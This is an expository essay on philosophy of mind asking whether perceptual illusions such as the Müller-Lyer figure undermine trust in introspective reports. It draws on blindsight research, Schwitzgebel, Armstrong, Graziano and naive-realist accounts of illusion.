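# Whether perceptual illusions undermine trust in introspective reports of subjective experience

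## The question and the terms it needs

In a perceptual illusion, something a person really perceives appears to have a property it lacks. In the best-known example, which the German sociologist Franz Carl Müller-Lyer described in 1889, two lines of the same length each have a pair of short fins at either end. The fins fold back over the shaft on one line, as on a double-headed arrow, and spread outwards on the other. The line with the spreading fins looks longer, even after a person has measured both lines and found them equal. Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, trace how the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn built theories of the mind on that persistence. Fodor and Pylyshyn reasoned that if knowing the true lengths doesn't change how the lines look, vision must be largely unaffected by belief.

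Nobody has settled what causes the illusion. Candidate explanations include averaging the shaft with its fins, misjudging where the shaft ends, eye movements that overshoot, and interpreting the fins as the corners of rooms or buildings. Several of these may operate at once. Amir and Firestone also reject the popular claim that people who grew up without right-angled buildings hardly see the illusion. They find the cross-cultural data inconsistent, and they point out that the illusion also affects non-human animals and people born blind who later gained sight. It therefore seems to be a stable feature of perception that affects even careful observers.

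Some philosophers and scientists think illusions also cast doubt on introspection, which is how people learn about their own experiences. If sight can mislead people about two lines on a page, introspection might mislead them about what seeing the lines is like. The remark "this one looks longer to me" would then need checking as much as the remark "this one is longer". Others answer that the illusion misleads people about the lines without affecting their knowledge of how the lines look. The dispute matters because many philosophers have treated knowledge of one's own experience as a foundation for other knowledge, and psychologists who study experience would have little evidence without people's reports of it.

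### From the lines to the report

Several steps separate the lines on the page from a person's remark about them. In perception, light from the object reaches the eye, and the visual system works out lengths, positions and colours. The person also has an experience, a mental state that there is something it is like to be in. Seeing one line as longer than another is such a state, but the early visual processing that finds the line's edges presumably is not. An experience's phenomenal character is what it is like for the person who has it. The person may then form an introspective judgement, a belief about her own current experience, such as that one line looks longer to her. An introspective report is a statement or other response that expresses such a judgement. In *Who's On First?*, Dennett (2003) divides the later steps in much the same way, into experiences, beliefs about them, the verbal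 judgements that express those beliefs, and utterances.

Something can go wrong at every link. In the Müller-Lyer figure, the error occurs at the first link, where the visual system misjudges the relative lengths of the lines. Information can also be lost between perception and experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) describes experiments in which photographs shown too briefly for people to see consciously still changed how fast they classified the words that followed.

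The question here concerns the link from experience to judgement. Suppose someone has just measured the lines, found them equal, and sincerely reports that they now look equal. She may be right, but the lines may still look as unequal as before, and she may be reporting what she knows about them instead of how they look. If so, she is right about the lines and wrong about her experience, the reverse of the ordinary viewer's position. A false judgement about one's own experience is an introspective error.

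Dennett points out that a person may have an experience without believing she has it, or believe she has an experience when she does not. The first is ignorance and the second is error, and critics of introspection usually allege both. *On the Unreliability of Introspection*, a commentary on the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's work, defines his "unreliability thesis" as the claim that people are prone to ignorance and error in their introspective judgements.

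A person can judge their experience correctly and still report it falsely, by lying, misspeaking or choosing the wrong word. Schwitzgebel (2007), in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, grants that a person looking at a bright red object in good light could hardly be mistaken about having an experience of redness, though she might choose the wrong word for an experience she otherwise knows perfectly well. That would be a mistake in language, not evidence against introspection.

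Reports can be nonverbal. In *Is there a neural common factor for visual illusions?*, participants saw two Müller-Lyer shafts on a screen. One had a fixed length of 8 degrees of visual angle (a thumbnail at arm's length covers one or two). The other started at a random length between 2 and 21 degrees, and participants adjusted it until the two looked equally long. The difference between the final setting and 8 degrees gives the size of the illusion. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, researchers can even set up tasks in which macaque monkeys signal whether they have the impression of seeing something.

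People who adjust a shaft in the Müller-Lyer figure may be expressing a judgement about the lines rather than about their experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that asking people to say when they experience a flash is much the same as asking them to say when the light flashes. But questions about experience and questions about the object can get different answers when people know they are seeing an illusion. Anyone familiar with the Müller-Lyer figure will say that the lines are equal but look unequal.

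### What introspection is, and how far anyone might trust it

Few philosophers would call a process introspective unless it yields judgements about one's own mind, rather than other minds or the outside world, and about what is happening now or has only just passed. A person who judges that her arms feel crossed may therefore be introspecting, but if she judges that they are crossed, her judgement is about her body. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* describes a man who wrongly believes he is angry because a friend, wanting to hide her own anger, told him so. His belief is about his own mind, but it came from testimony rather than introspection, so its falsity doesn't count against introspection.

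Philosophers disagree about whether introspection detects experiences much as the eyes detect objects. In this report, the word therefore means whatever process normally leads a person to judgements about her own current experience, which is close to Schwitzgebel's usage. A richer definition would decide the main question in advance, because introspection would by definition share the failings of the senses if it were an "inner sense" and be free of them if it were a direct grasp of experience.

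The topic does not include knowledge of one's motives. Psychologists have found that shoppers often cannot say what made them prefer one pair of stockings to another. Schwitzgebel remarks that not knowing why one chose something is quite different from being unable to tell what one's visual experience is like while looking at it.

*Meditations on First Philosophy* (Descartes, 1641) made famous the most trusting view of introspection. In the Second Meditation, Descartes rejects everything he can doubt, and to make the test severe he imagines a powerful being bent on deceiving him. He may have no body, and the light he sees, the noise he hears and the heat he feels may all belong to a dream. Yet he writes that he certainly *seems* to see light, hear a noise and feel heat, and that "this cannot be false". Everyday speech follows a similar pattern, as Frankish (2025) observes in *Consciousness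 is not what it seems* before attacking this view of introspection. A person who suspects that the lighting is misleading stops saying that a dress is yellow and says that it seems yellow, and people normally accept that without further question.

Readers commonly take Descartes to mean that introspective judgements are infallible, meaning that a person cannot judge by introspection that she is in a certain mental state unless she is in it. Infallibility would rule out error but not ignorance, because someone whose introspective judgements were all true might still have experiences she made no judgement about.

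Philosophers have sometimes used "incorrigible" and "indubitable" for the same idea, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes them. A judgement is incorrigible if nobody else can have grounds for correcting it, and indubitable if the person who makes it can have no grounds for rejecting it. A judgement could fit either description and still be false. If the woman who says that the lines now look equal is mistaken, perhaps nobody will ever find out. A ruler exposes the illusion about the lines, but scientists have no accepted behavioural or physiological measure that overrides a person's report of her experience, even when she is reporting pain.

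"Reliable" is a weaker term, since a reliable process can be wrong as long as it is right often enough to deserve trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia adapts an image from the philosopher Crispin Wright to show how a person might have a privileged view and still be mistaken. The person holding a kaleidoscope is the natural one to ask about the colours inside it, but she may be colour-blind without knowing it, and a bystander who knows the toy's design might correct her about the pattern's symmetry.

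### The main argument

The case for extending the lesson of illusions to introspection runs as follows.

1. Perception is incomplete and sometimes inaccurate.
2. Introspection is a process of the same kind.
3. So introspective judgements can be incomplete and inaccurate.
4. Reports of experience rest on such judgements.
5. So these reports deserve no special trust.

Premise 1 is hard to dispute. Zavagno (2023), in *Illusion as a Cognitive Clash Rooted in Perception*, objects to calling illusions errors of the visual system, and instead treats an illusion as a clash between what a person sees and what she believes she should see, given what she knows about the object. But the premise requires only that someone who judged by looks alone would get the lengths wrong, whether or not the visual system has malfunctioned.

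Most of the dispute is about premise 2, the likeness between introspection and perception. William James asserted a version of it in 1890, when he wrote that introspection is fallible and that its difficulty is "simply that of all observation of whatever kind". Similarly, Frankish argues that any physical mechanism that detected the qualities of experience would be prone to error, as the senses are. Opponents appeal to acquaintance, a supposed direct awareness of one's own experience that involves no representation. If people have such awareness, introspection differs from sight, which goes wrong by representing things falsely.

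The conclusion also doesn't follow from premise 3 alone. If introspective judgements *can* be wrong, they are not all infallible, but they may still be reliable. People trust their eyes to cross a road despite the Müller-Lyer figure, and the person with the kaleidoscope is still the one to ask. To deny introspective reports special trust, meaning more trust than a careful observer of the outside world would earn, one needs evidence of how often and under what conditions introspection fails. Even if that denial is correct, the reports might still deserve a lot of ordinary trust. Schwitzgebel considers the judgement that one is having a reddish experience about as secure as the judgement that one has paper in one's hands, and he thinks both are about as secure as anyone could reasonably wish.

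### How much people might be wrong about

Critics of introspection differ in what they think people get wrong. The mildest claim is that people get details wrong. For example, early experimental psychologists asked observers to judge whether one visual sensation was exactly twice as intense as another, and the observers probably made some mistakes. According to Schwitzgebel, most philosophers who reject infallibility concede little more than this. They allow mistakes that are brief or minute, or that occur only under stress, in illness or in thought experiments involving a neurosurgeon.

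Schwitzgebel makes a bolder claim, that people grossly and persistently misjudge the broad character of their experience, even when they reflect carefully in favourable conditions. His test questions include whether joy always has the same felt core and how much of the visual field appears sharp at any one moment. Frankish goes further and defends illusionism, the view that phenomenal character does not exist but introspection makes it seem to. On this view, people are wrong about whether they have phenomenal experience at all.

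Evidence for a milder claim does not automatically support a bolder one. For example, viewers of the Müller-Lyer figure misjudge the relative length of its lines but correctly judge that there are two of them, that they are straight and that they have fins. Their error does not show that sight is generally wrong about the layout of a page, let alone that the page is blank. Similarly, an experiment showing that people misjudge the exact shade of an afterimage would leave open whether they correctly judge how far out their visual field looks sharp.

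Proof that they are wrong about the sharpness would not show that they have no visual experience either. On the face of it, it would suggest that they do, because they can be wrong about how the scene looks to them only if it looks some way to them. *Sceptical Alternatives* contrasts illusionism with "fallibilist realism", on which experiences exist and people can be mistaken about them. An illusionist may redescribe the same mistakes as false beliefs with no phenomenal character behind them, but that requires a separate argument, which further examples of mistakes would not provide.

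## Being wrong about the world and being wrong about experience

A person who looks at the Müller-Lyer figure and says "the top line is longer" is wrong, but she can be right if she says "the top line looks longer to me". The figure counts as an illusion only if such descriptions are true, because if the lines looked equal to everybody, there would be no mismatch between how they look and how long they are. An ordinary illusion therefore involves a false judgement about the world and, as far as anyone can tell, a true one about experience.

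In *Qualia realists* (qualia are the felt qualities of experience), the blogger jacktlab puts phantom limb pain in the same class. Some amputees feel pain in a limb they can see is missing. They presumably don't believe the limb is there, but the experience inclines them to believe it, much as the figure inclines people to think the lines are unequal. An amputee who says "my foot hurts" is wrong if she means that the foot is still there, but she may be right that she is in pain and that the pain feels as if it were in a foot.

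In a hallucination, unlike an illusion, the person perceives no object at all. Someone who hallucinates a cat on the bed is wrong about what is on the bed, but she may still describe her experience accurately. Dreams also seem to involve experience without a perceived object, and philosophers since Descartes have usually supposed that a dreamer can still be right about how things seem to her. Schwitzgebel doubts this because he has mistaken a seal for his sister in dreams and noticed nothing odd. He thinks a dreamer's conviction that she is having a reddish experience might be equally baseless. Perhaps people rarely experience colour in their sleep and merely judge that they do.

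### Perception without experience

Hallucinations show that a person can have an experience while perceiving nothing. Perception without experience is harder to establish, though some definitions of perception allow it. According to *Consciousness and Criterion*, the philosopher Ned Block follows Tyler Burge in defining perception as a kind of objective sensory representation, which does not require the perceiver to be conscious of anything.

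The best-known candidate came from the Cambridge laboratory of the psychologist Larry Weiskrantz. He had removed a monkey's primary visual cortex, an area at the back of the brain, and a year later the monkey, Helen, seemed completely blind. In *Phenomenal consciousness*, one of Weiskrantz's doctoral students recalls sitting with her and giving her treats whenever she tried to use her eyes. Within hours she was reaching for pieces of apple. Seven years later she could run around an arena, dodge obstacles and pick peanuts off the floor.

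Helen could not say whether she experienced anything. Human patients with similar damage can say, and many deny seeing anything in the affected part of the visual field. The most studied patient, GY, lost most of the primary visual cortex on one side after a traffic accident at age eight, and he reports having lost all vision to his right. Yet when researchers make him choose which way something on that side is moving, in some conditions he can be right almost every time. Weiskrantz called this ability blindsight, and most researchers have taken it to be perception without experience.

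The philosopher Ian Phillips, in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, argues that blindsight patients do have visual experiences, but weak and strange ones that they are reluctant to report. He relies on signal detection theory, a mathematical model of how people decide whether something is present. The theory distinguishes sensitivity, which is how well a person's responses separate presence from absence, from her criterion, which is how much evidence she requires before saying yes. Two people with equally good hearing may differ in how often they report hearing a faint doorbell, because one says yes only when she is sure. In a published debate, Phillips and Block discuss the resulting "problem of the criterion". Someone who denies seeing a thing but can still tell what it is may have seen it consciously and set a strict standard for saying so. A forced-choice task avoids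 this problem because she only has to pick the answer better supported by the faint signal.

Changing the question changes what patients report. In 2001, Petra Stoerig and Erhardt Barth asked GY to respond whenever he *saw* a bright patch, and he reported almost nothing in his blind field. When they asked him to respond whenever he was *aware* of something, he responded across large parts of it. He has described a moving stimulus as like "a black shadow moving on a black background". Another patient, SL, first classified each trial as seen or guessed. When she later used four grades of clarity, she reported weak experiences on some trials that she would have called guesses. On trials where she reported no experience, she did no better than chance.

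Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, reply that SL performed at chance in four of her five tasks yet reported awareness on more than half the trials. What she was aware of was often not the feature she had to judge. Michel and Lau accept that some patients experience some stimuli, especially fast movement at high contrast, but argue that a vague sense of something happening cannot explain a correct answer about a specific feature.

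They also cite an experiment in which researchers showed GY weaker stimuli on his good side, so that he judged them equally well on both sides. He reported awareness on 43% of trials on the good side and 3% on the blind side. Phillips thinks equal scores can come from different experiences. For example, a colour-blind driver can read a traffic light by the position of the lamp, while someone who cannot recognise shapes can read it by colour. If GY's experiences on the two sides differ similarly, he may use a stricter criterion for reporting awareness of the unfamiliar ones.

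Michel and Lau find it odd that GY would be so much stricter about reporting experience on his blind side than on the other in the same session, when he was equally willing to bet money on his answers on both sides. They also suggest that the brain may have a criterion of its own, a level of activity below which no experience occurs. Neurons that respond to elephants fire occasionally in everyone without causing faint experiences of elephants. If the signals from GY's blind field stay below that level, he is right to deny seeing anything.

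*Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing* (Kronemer, Gobo and colleagues, 2025), a study of eight people with this kind of blindness, supports Phillips about at least one patient. The researchers recorded changes in pupil size, blinking and tiny eye movements. One man, P4, reported no awareness of stimuli in his blind field, but his eyes responded to them. When the researchers asked him to report any sensation, even one that seemed unrelated to the task, he reported sensing about half of the stimuli, as a "feeling of movement" or a vibration. He had never connected these sensations with sight. Another patient rarely reported awareness, but her blinks and eye movements also responded. The researchers could not tell whether she was processing the stimuli unconsciously or failing to report an experience.

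The wider dispute is still open. *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness* favours weak conscious vision but does not rule out blindsight, whereas *Acute requirement for the hippocampus in putatively conscious vision*, a study of mice, keeps the older description, on which patients lose the experience of seeing. If the older description is right, the patients' denials are accurate introspective reports. If Phillips is right, the denials leave out real experiences, although the patients may know about those experiences and not count them as seeing. P4 did misunderstand his own sensations, but they were unusual ones caused by brain damage, so his case is weak evidence about how accurately sighted people judge the look of two lines.

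### Illusions about experience

An illusion about experience would incline a person to believe that something looks a certain way to her when it doesn't. In jacktlab's version of the Müller-Lyer figure, the viewer feels sure that the top line looks longer to her, but it doesn't look longer.

In an illusion about experience, a person would be inclined to believe that a line looks longer to her when it doesn't. Many people find this incoherent at first, as jacktlab once did, because they assume that if the line seems to her to look longer, it does look longer. But the definition requires only an inclination to believe something about the look, and belief and look already differ in the ordinary figure, where the line still looks longer to people who believe that it isn't. Someone could rule out illusions about experience by holding that how things look to a person consists in how she is inclined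 to judge that they look. This is one way to defend the slogan that, for experience, appearance is reality, but it is a substantial theory and needs its own argument.

Schwitzgebel imagines neurosurgeons who directly cause the judgement "I am having a reddish experience" while suppressing the experience. He sees no reason to call this impossible except a prior commitment to the infallibility of introspection. His example makes being wrong about one's own experience seem coherent, but it gives no reason to think that such errors occur.

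In practice, the two kinds of error are hard to tell apart. jacktlab describes an imaginary patient whose eyes register only light and dark but who insists that she sees in full colour. She names the colours of bananas and grass correctly, but she does no better than chance with an unfamiliar piece of cloth, and she may give a different answer when she sees it again. Perhaps her experience is entirely grey and she wrongly believes that it is coloured, which would be an illusion about experience. But she might experience vivid colours that have little to do with the objects in front of her, in which case her mistakes would be about the cloth. Or she might experience some other quality, such as a texture, that she has learned to call colour. jacktlab points out that she couldn't tell by introspection which of these was true.

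A reader of the post replied that someone can believe in qualia without believing that people always classify them correctly. That is a fair defence of qualia, but the reader is conceding that introspection can go wrong. If the patient classifies a grey experience as a coloured one, she has misjudged her own experience.

jacktlab also mentions a real patient, whom Norman Geschwind and Michael Fusillo described in 1966. He could match and sort colours without error but could not name the colours he saw, and he gave wrong names instead of admitting that he didn't know. jacktlab challenges believers in qualia to describe his experience without supposing that he was wrong about it. One fairly simple answer is that he saw colours normally and had lost the connection between seeing them and naming them. In that case his answers were wrong, but they may not have expressed any judgement about how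 the colours looked to him.

The philosopher Pete Mandik's story is similarly ambiguous. On LSD, he had an intense experience of understanding a German film, although he doesn't speak German and never asked himself what the characters were saying. jacktlab thinks Mandik was wrong about his experience, since he had understood nothing. But Mandik may have had a *feeling* of understanding and been wrong only about whether he understood the film.

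Even a clear mistake about experience need not be an illusion, because an illusion persists after a person knows better. If someone misjudges her experience and corrects herself as soon as she attends more carefully, she has made an introspective error, but the mistaken impression does not persist. Critics of introspection can base their case on such errors without showing that they are illusions.

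### Two senses of "appears"

Some philosophers argue that even these errors are impossible, because people who describe their experience are describing how things appear, and nobody can be mistaken about appearances. In their view, if it appears to someone that one line appears longer than another, then it does appear longer.

Schwitzgebel answers that this argument conflates two uses of "appears". Someone who says "it appears to me that the Democrats are headed for defeat" is giving a cautious opinion about an election, and isn't claiming to have any particular experience, such as a mental picture of defeated Democrats. Someone who knows the Müller-Lyer figure and says that the top line appears longer is describing her visual experience. She has no doubt that the lines are equal, so she isn't offering even a cautious opinion about their lengths.

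Someone who sincerely says "it appears to me" to express a cautious opinion can hardly be wrong, because she claims little more than that she holds the opinion. The truth of a description of an experience depends on what the experience is like. Schwitzgebel therefore translates "it appears that it appears longer" as something like "in my opinion, my visual experience is of a longer line", and a person can sincerely hold that opinion and be wrong.

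Schwitzgebel describes someone looking at a perfect cross. In the horizontal-vertical illusion, an upright line tends to look longer than a level one of the same length. Suppose the observer is told that the cross *may* produce this illusion, and is asked whether one of its lines looks longer to her. She already knows that they are equal, so any hesitation must be about how they look to her. Schwitzgebel expects that people in her position will often be unsure and change their minds. She might miss an illusion that is part of her experience, or report a slight one that she isn't experiencing because a theory has led her to expect it.

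Schwitzgebel offers this as a plausible description, not an experimental result, and there are other ways to understand it. The look of the cross might change as her attention moves from one line to the other, in which case she could be right both times. Or there might be no definite fact about whether one line looks longer, and her hesitation would then reflect her experience accurately. But error is possible even so. An observer who reports that the upright line looks definitely longer, when there is no definite fact about it, is mistaken. The cross does seem to refute the claim that nobody can misjudge appearances, but the mistake is about a barely noticeable difference, so it leaves open whether people are often wrong about anything larger.

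### What agreement about illusions shows

People agree, usually without hesitation, about which line in the Müller-Lyer figure looks longer, and vision science depends on that agreement. Measuring the lines with a ruler shows only that they are equal, so to discover the illusion, someone also had to report that they look unequal, and others had to look and find the same. Every textbook illusion discovered this way is a small success for reports of how things look.

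The report of a viewer who knows the lines are equal is especially useful evidence. Schwitzgebel suspects that people often work out what their experience must be like from what they know about the object in front of them. If this viewer did that after measuring the lines, she would say they look equal. But she says they look unequal, so something other than her knowledge of their lengths must be guiding her report.

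The reports also vary in orderly ways. Phillips (2016), in *Naïve Realism and the Science of (Some) Illusions*, describes a 1923 experiment in which Marjorie Bates told some observers to take in the total impression of the figure and others to concentrate on the two lines. The illusion was weaker for those who concentrated on the lines. In 2014 Matthew Mundy showed people large letters made up of smaller ones and had them spend five minutes reading out either the large letters or the small ones. The illusion then became stronger for those who had read the large letters and weaker for those who had read the small ones. People who were inventing their answers would be unlikely to produce such a pattern.

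Pupil size provides an independent check on reports of brightness. Kronemer and colleagues used the glare illusion, in which part of a pattern looks brighter than it is. Their healthy participants rated the glare pattern brighter than a comparison pattern. In the parts of the visual field where participants could see normally, their pupils constricted more for the illusory brightness, as they did for real brightness. Pupil size doesn't measure experience directly, and some unconscious process might control it. But when ratings and pupil size both depart from the physical brightness in the same direction, the ratings probably reflect something in the person's visual system.

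Agreement doesn't prove that introspective reports are accurate, because people with similar minds might all misjudge their experience in the same way. But it is good evidence that the reports are accurate for the simple comparisons people agree on, such as which of two lines looks longer, where the difference is large and the observer can look again. As the cross shows, confidence can fade quickly when the difference becomes slight.

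### Placing the error outside the experience

In the ordinary illusion discussed so far, a person correctly reports an experience that misrepresents the lines. This fits the common view that experiences represent the world, sometimes falsely. Naive realists reject that view. They hold that when a person sees something, the thing and the properties she sees are literally part of her experience, so she could not have had that same experience if the thing had lacked those properties. Illusions seem to refute naive realism. The Müller-Lyer lines look unequal but are equal, so there is no inequality to be part of anyone's experience of them.

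Phillips offers naive realists a way to explain illusions, using an account of "looks" that he takes from the philosopher M. G. F. Martin. To say that a thing looks bent, on this account, is to say that its look resembles, in some relevant way, the look that bent things typically have. A straight stick half under water can look bent in this sense while still being visibly the straight stick it is. It strikes people as similar to a bent stick, and they are inclined to respond to it accordingly. On this view, the experience contains only the real stick in its real surroundings, and the error is in the judgment that the stick is bent.

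Phillips applies this idea to the Müller-Lyer figure in two ways. In one, the figure with spreading fins really is larger overall than the other, and its size influences viewers' answers even though they mean to compare only the shafts. They perceive a real difference but treat it as a difference between the shafts. Bates's and Mundy's results fit this well, because the illusion weakens when people concentrate on the parts.

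His alternative uses signal detection theory. Experiments show that the fins leave people as sensitive as before to differences in length but shift the point at which they call a line long. Phillips suggests that viewers see the real lengths and that the fins change the standard against which they naturally compare them. One objection is that this makes the illusion a habit of judgement rather than an illusion of sight. He replies by contrasting the illusion with an experiment in which people judged whether the middle of three dots was out of line. They could deliberately adopt an odd standard, as if comparing the dots with a curve, and there is little reason to think that the dots looked different to them. The fins change the standard without any such decision, and Phillips argues that this is a change in how people see the lines.

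He doesn't claim that either account is correct for any particular illusion, and leaves that question to future experiments. Neither account could apply to hallucination, because there is no object whose real properties could be part of the experience. Many naive realists hold that hallucinating is a fundamentally different kind of state from seeing, even when the person cannot tell the two apart by reflection.

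Naive realism protects introspection less than it might seem to, because removing the error from a viewer's experience makes it easier for her to be mistaken about what that experience contains. Her report "The top line looks longer to me" remains true on both of Phillips's accounts, because the line does strike her as a longer line would. But if she adds that her experience itself presents two unequal shafts, both accounts imply that she is wrong. And if she is responding to the size of the whole figure, she is also wrong about which feature she is responding to.

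## Whether introspection is a kind of perception

If people can be wrong about what their own experience contains, they must learn about it by a process that can go wrong. According to premise 2 of the main argument, that process is of the same kind as perception. John Locke came close to saying so in 1690, when he wrote that the mind's power to perceive its own operations "might properly enough be call'd internal Sense". Philosophers who agree with him hold an inner-sense theory of introspection.

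### A scanner in the brain

The best-known modern version comes from the philosopher David Armstrong, who called introspection a "self-scanning process in the brain". On his view, a person's pain is one state, and a separate process detects it and makes her aware of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Armstrong thought this detection was quick and involved no reasoning, much like feeling pressure on one's back. He also thought it usually runs in the background, although people can introspect deliberately. William Lycan defends a similar theory but gives attention a larger role.

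Armstrong compared this inner awareness with proprioception, the sense by which people know with their eyes shut how far an elbow is bent. The brain is part of the body too, so perhaps one part of it can sense what another part is doing. He also described a long-distance truck driver who steers and avoids traffic for miles on "automatic pilot". The driver perceives the road but isn't aware of perceiving it because, on Armstrong's theory, the scanner hasn't picked up his perceptions. The example isn't decisive, because a driver who remembers nothing of the last ten miles may have been fully aware of them and then forgotten.

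The theory allows for introspective error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Mind/Brain Identity Theory* argues that if a sensation and a person's awareness of it are two different things, either could occur without the other. A scanner might miss a pain or register one that isn't there. Defenders of acquaintance deny that an experience and the awareness of it are separate in this way. But even if they are separate, that doesn't show how often the scanner fails.

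Critics point out that introspection has no organ like the eye, though Armstrong replied that proprioception has none either. A more important difference is that a tomato looks a certain way to a person who sees it, but her experience of the tomato doesn't seem to have an appearance of its own when she notices it. Supporters and opponents of inner sense have tended to agree about this. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, the lines still look unequal after a person learns that they are equal. If introspection has no appearances of its own, nothing comparable could persist after she corrected a mistake about her experience. An inner-sense theorist can reply that a faulty introspective mechanism might still leave her stubbornly inclined to believe something false, and that an illusion about experience requires nothing more.

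Introspection can also change what it examines. Christopher Hill, who accepts that introspection detects mental states, argues that attending to an experience can strengthen it, enrich it or even create it. Staring at two lines doesn't make either of them longer, but concentrating on a faint ache may make it stronger. Someone who then reports a strong ache may be right about the ache she has now and wrong about the one she had a moment ago.

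The philosopher Paul Churchland claimed that introspection is about as accurate as the senses. He held that people learn to apply concepts such as pain to their inner states, much as they learn to apply concepts such as tree to what they see, and that they can misapply either kind. Schwitzgebel (2011), in *Introspection, What?*, describes how expectation might cause such a mistake. A man sees someone move behind him with a red-hot poker, feels a startling touch on his neck, and judges that he is feeling heat and pain, though the other person has touched him with an ice cube. He is wrong about the object, but it is less clear that he is wrong about his sensation. Schwitzgebel allows that the expectation may have made him really feel heat for a moment.

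### The headless woman

An inner sense might leave things out without getting anything wrong. Armstrong (1968), in *The headless woman illusion and the defence of materialism*, used a stage trick to explain how people can pass from an omission to an error. A woman appears on a lit stage in front of a dark background, with a black cloth over her head, so she looks headless. The audience goes from not seeing that she has a head, which is only a lack of information, to thinking they see that she has no head, which is an error.

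Armstrong was answering an objection to materialism, the view that the mind is entirely physical. Opponents had argued that experiences don't appear to be brain processes, so materialists must admit that introspection at least creates the illusion that materialism is false. Armstrong accepted this and tried to explain the illusion. He argued that introspection doesn't show people that their experiences are brain processes, and they mistakenly conclude that it shows their experiences are not brain processes. People would make the same mistake if materialism were true, so the way experiences appear is no evidence against it.

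One weakness of this explanation is that people who fail to perceive something don't usually perceive it as absent. A newsreader behind a desk doesn't look legless. The stage trick works because the cloth blends into the background, so the audience seems to see empty space where the head should be. For Armstrong's comparison to work, something in introspection would have to create a similar appearance of absence, and a mere lack of information about the brain doesn't seem to be enough. Introspection also doesn't reveal that the belief that Paris is the capital of France is a brain state, yet few people find that belief mysterious in the way they find pain mysterious.

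A person can also decline to take the step. If she says only that her pain doesn't seem to her to be a brain process, her report is true, and her introspection is incomplete but not inaccurate. *Headlessness without Illusions* (2020) defends roughly this position, holding that experience is real but introspection doesn't reveal something about its nature.

Even if Armstrong is right, the mistake he describes is about what experiences are made of. Someone can know that a pain is sharp and in her left knee without knowing whether it is a brain process, just as people could tell that water was cold before anyone knew its chemistry. His paper therefore gives little reason to doubt a viewer who says one line looks longer to her.

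### A simplified model of attention

The neuroscientist Michael Graziano describes a mechanism that would cause errors other than omissions. His *Why you don’t know your own mind* starts from the example of a person looking at a chair. Information about the chair enters her visual system, her brain builds a "quick-and-dirty" model of it, and her thinking draws on that model, which lets her talk about the chair. Graziano argues that the brain models its own activity in the same way and that these models are also simplifications.

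His attention schema theory applies this idea to attention, the process by which the brain handles some signals more fully than others. When someone follows one voice at a noisy party, the signals from that voice outcompete the rest. Graziano proposes that the brain needs a running description of this process to control it, just as it needs a description of where the arms are to move them. A description that included every neuron would be useless for that, so the brain describes attention roughly, as something like a power to take hold of things with the mind, and leaves out the physical details. A person who introspects has access to this description and not to the process itself, so she sincerely reports an inner awareness that doesn't seem physical.

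Graziano, whom some critics class as an illusionist, objects to readers who think he denies that consciousness exists. He claims that the consciousness people have differs from the consciousness they think they have, and he says he is certain of this mismatch. In his view, their consciousness probably lacks some of the features they attribute to it and probably has others they don't know about. In the terms used earlier, he is alleging both error and ignorance.

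But a simplified model can still be accurate about some things. A map of an underground railway leaves out the depth of the tunnels and draws curved tracks as straight, but passengers can still rely on it for the order of the stations. If Graziano is right about what the attention model is for, it should be fairly accurate about what a person is attending to, because a brain that got this wrong would control attention badly. It could be much less accurate about what attention is. A viewer of the Müller-Lyer figure might then be right that she is aware of the top line but badly wrong about what her awareness is. The theory therefore gives much more reason to distrust people's views about the nature of consciousness than to distrust their everyday reports of what they notice.

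### Judging experience by looking outwards

Other philosophers think people learn about their experience without examining it. Gilbert Harman asks readers to look at a tree and try to attend to their visual experience of it. He predicts they will find only features of the tree, such as its colours. If he is right, introspection may begin with a judgement about the world.

Fred Dretske compares introspection to finding out one thing by perceiving another, as when a person learns her weight by looking at a bathroom scale. Similarly, she can learn how her vision represents a tree by considering how the tree appears to be. Alex Byrne suggests that people can find out their own beliefs by following a simple rule, just as someone who hears the doorbell may follow the rule of believing that there is a person at the door. Byrne's rule is "If P, believe that you believe that P." Someone who wrongly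 thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia and follows this rule concludes that she believes Sydney is the capital, which is true even though her starting point was false.

In Dretske's comparison, a person who reads a faulty bathroom scale will be wrong about her weight. But if a line only looks longer, she can still correctly conclude that she is seeing it *as* longer, because that conclusion doesn't depend on the line's true length. On this account, the Müller-Lyer illusion is an error in her perception of the lines and doesn't undermine her report of how they look.

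A person is more likely to misjudge how something looks to her when she believes it differs from how it looks. If two lines look unequal to her but she has measured them and found them equal, reasoning from that belief will lead her to conclude wrongly that they look equal. To judge correctly, she has to start from how the lines look, so she needs some way to distinguish that from what she believes about them. It is hard to see how she could do this without some sensitivity to her own visual state, which is close to what inner-sense theorists proposed.

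Blurred vision raises a related difficulty. A short-sighted person who takes off her glasses doesn't usually judge that the trees have lost their edges, yet she can tell that her view of them is blurred. Critics of the outward-looking account, including Ned Block and Amy Kind, argue that people can attend directly to blurriness and to phosphenes, the small lights they see when they press on their eyes. A defender might answer that blurred vision supplies less information about where the edges are. But the person still has to notice that the fault is in her eyesight and not in the trees, and she can't learn that by looking harder at the trees.

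### Many processes at once

Schwitzgebel thinks each of these theories describes part of what people do. He compares introspection to taking in a poster at a science fair. Visitors have no special faculty for this. They look at the poster, listen to its author, ask questions and rule out readings that seem too foolish. He thinks people judge their own experience in a similar way, using whatever means are available.

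His main example is a rain-soaked tree outside his window. He judges that his experience of the leaves is greenish, perhaps partly because he knows he is looking at leaves in good light. When he fixes his gaze on the rightmost branches, he can't make out the leaves on the left, and he takes this as a sign that his experience there is indistinct. He crosses his eyes, expecting to see two trees, but the tree only blurs and swims. So he wonders whether he crossed his eyes properly, tries again, and considers whether there was a second tree that he failed to notice. He suspects that paintings and photographs also encourage him to think of his visual experience as flat.

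Ordinary seeing is part of the process here, so introspection can't be a separate scanner that starts only after vision has finished. But Schwitzgebel doesn't think people merely work out their experience from their surroundings. He expects that if a prankster secretly made him colour-blind, he would notice the change while looking at leaves he knew to be green. He also gives the example of a song that has been running through his head. Nothing around him shows what he was imagining a few seconds ago, and he can't make a claim about that moment true by imagining something now, so his judgement must depend fairly directly on the imagery itself.

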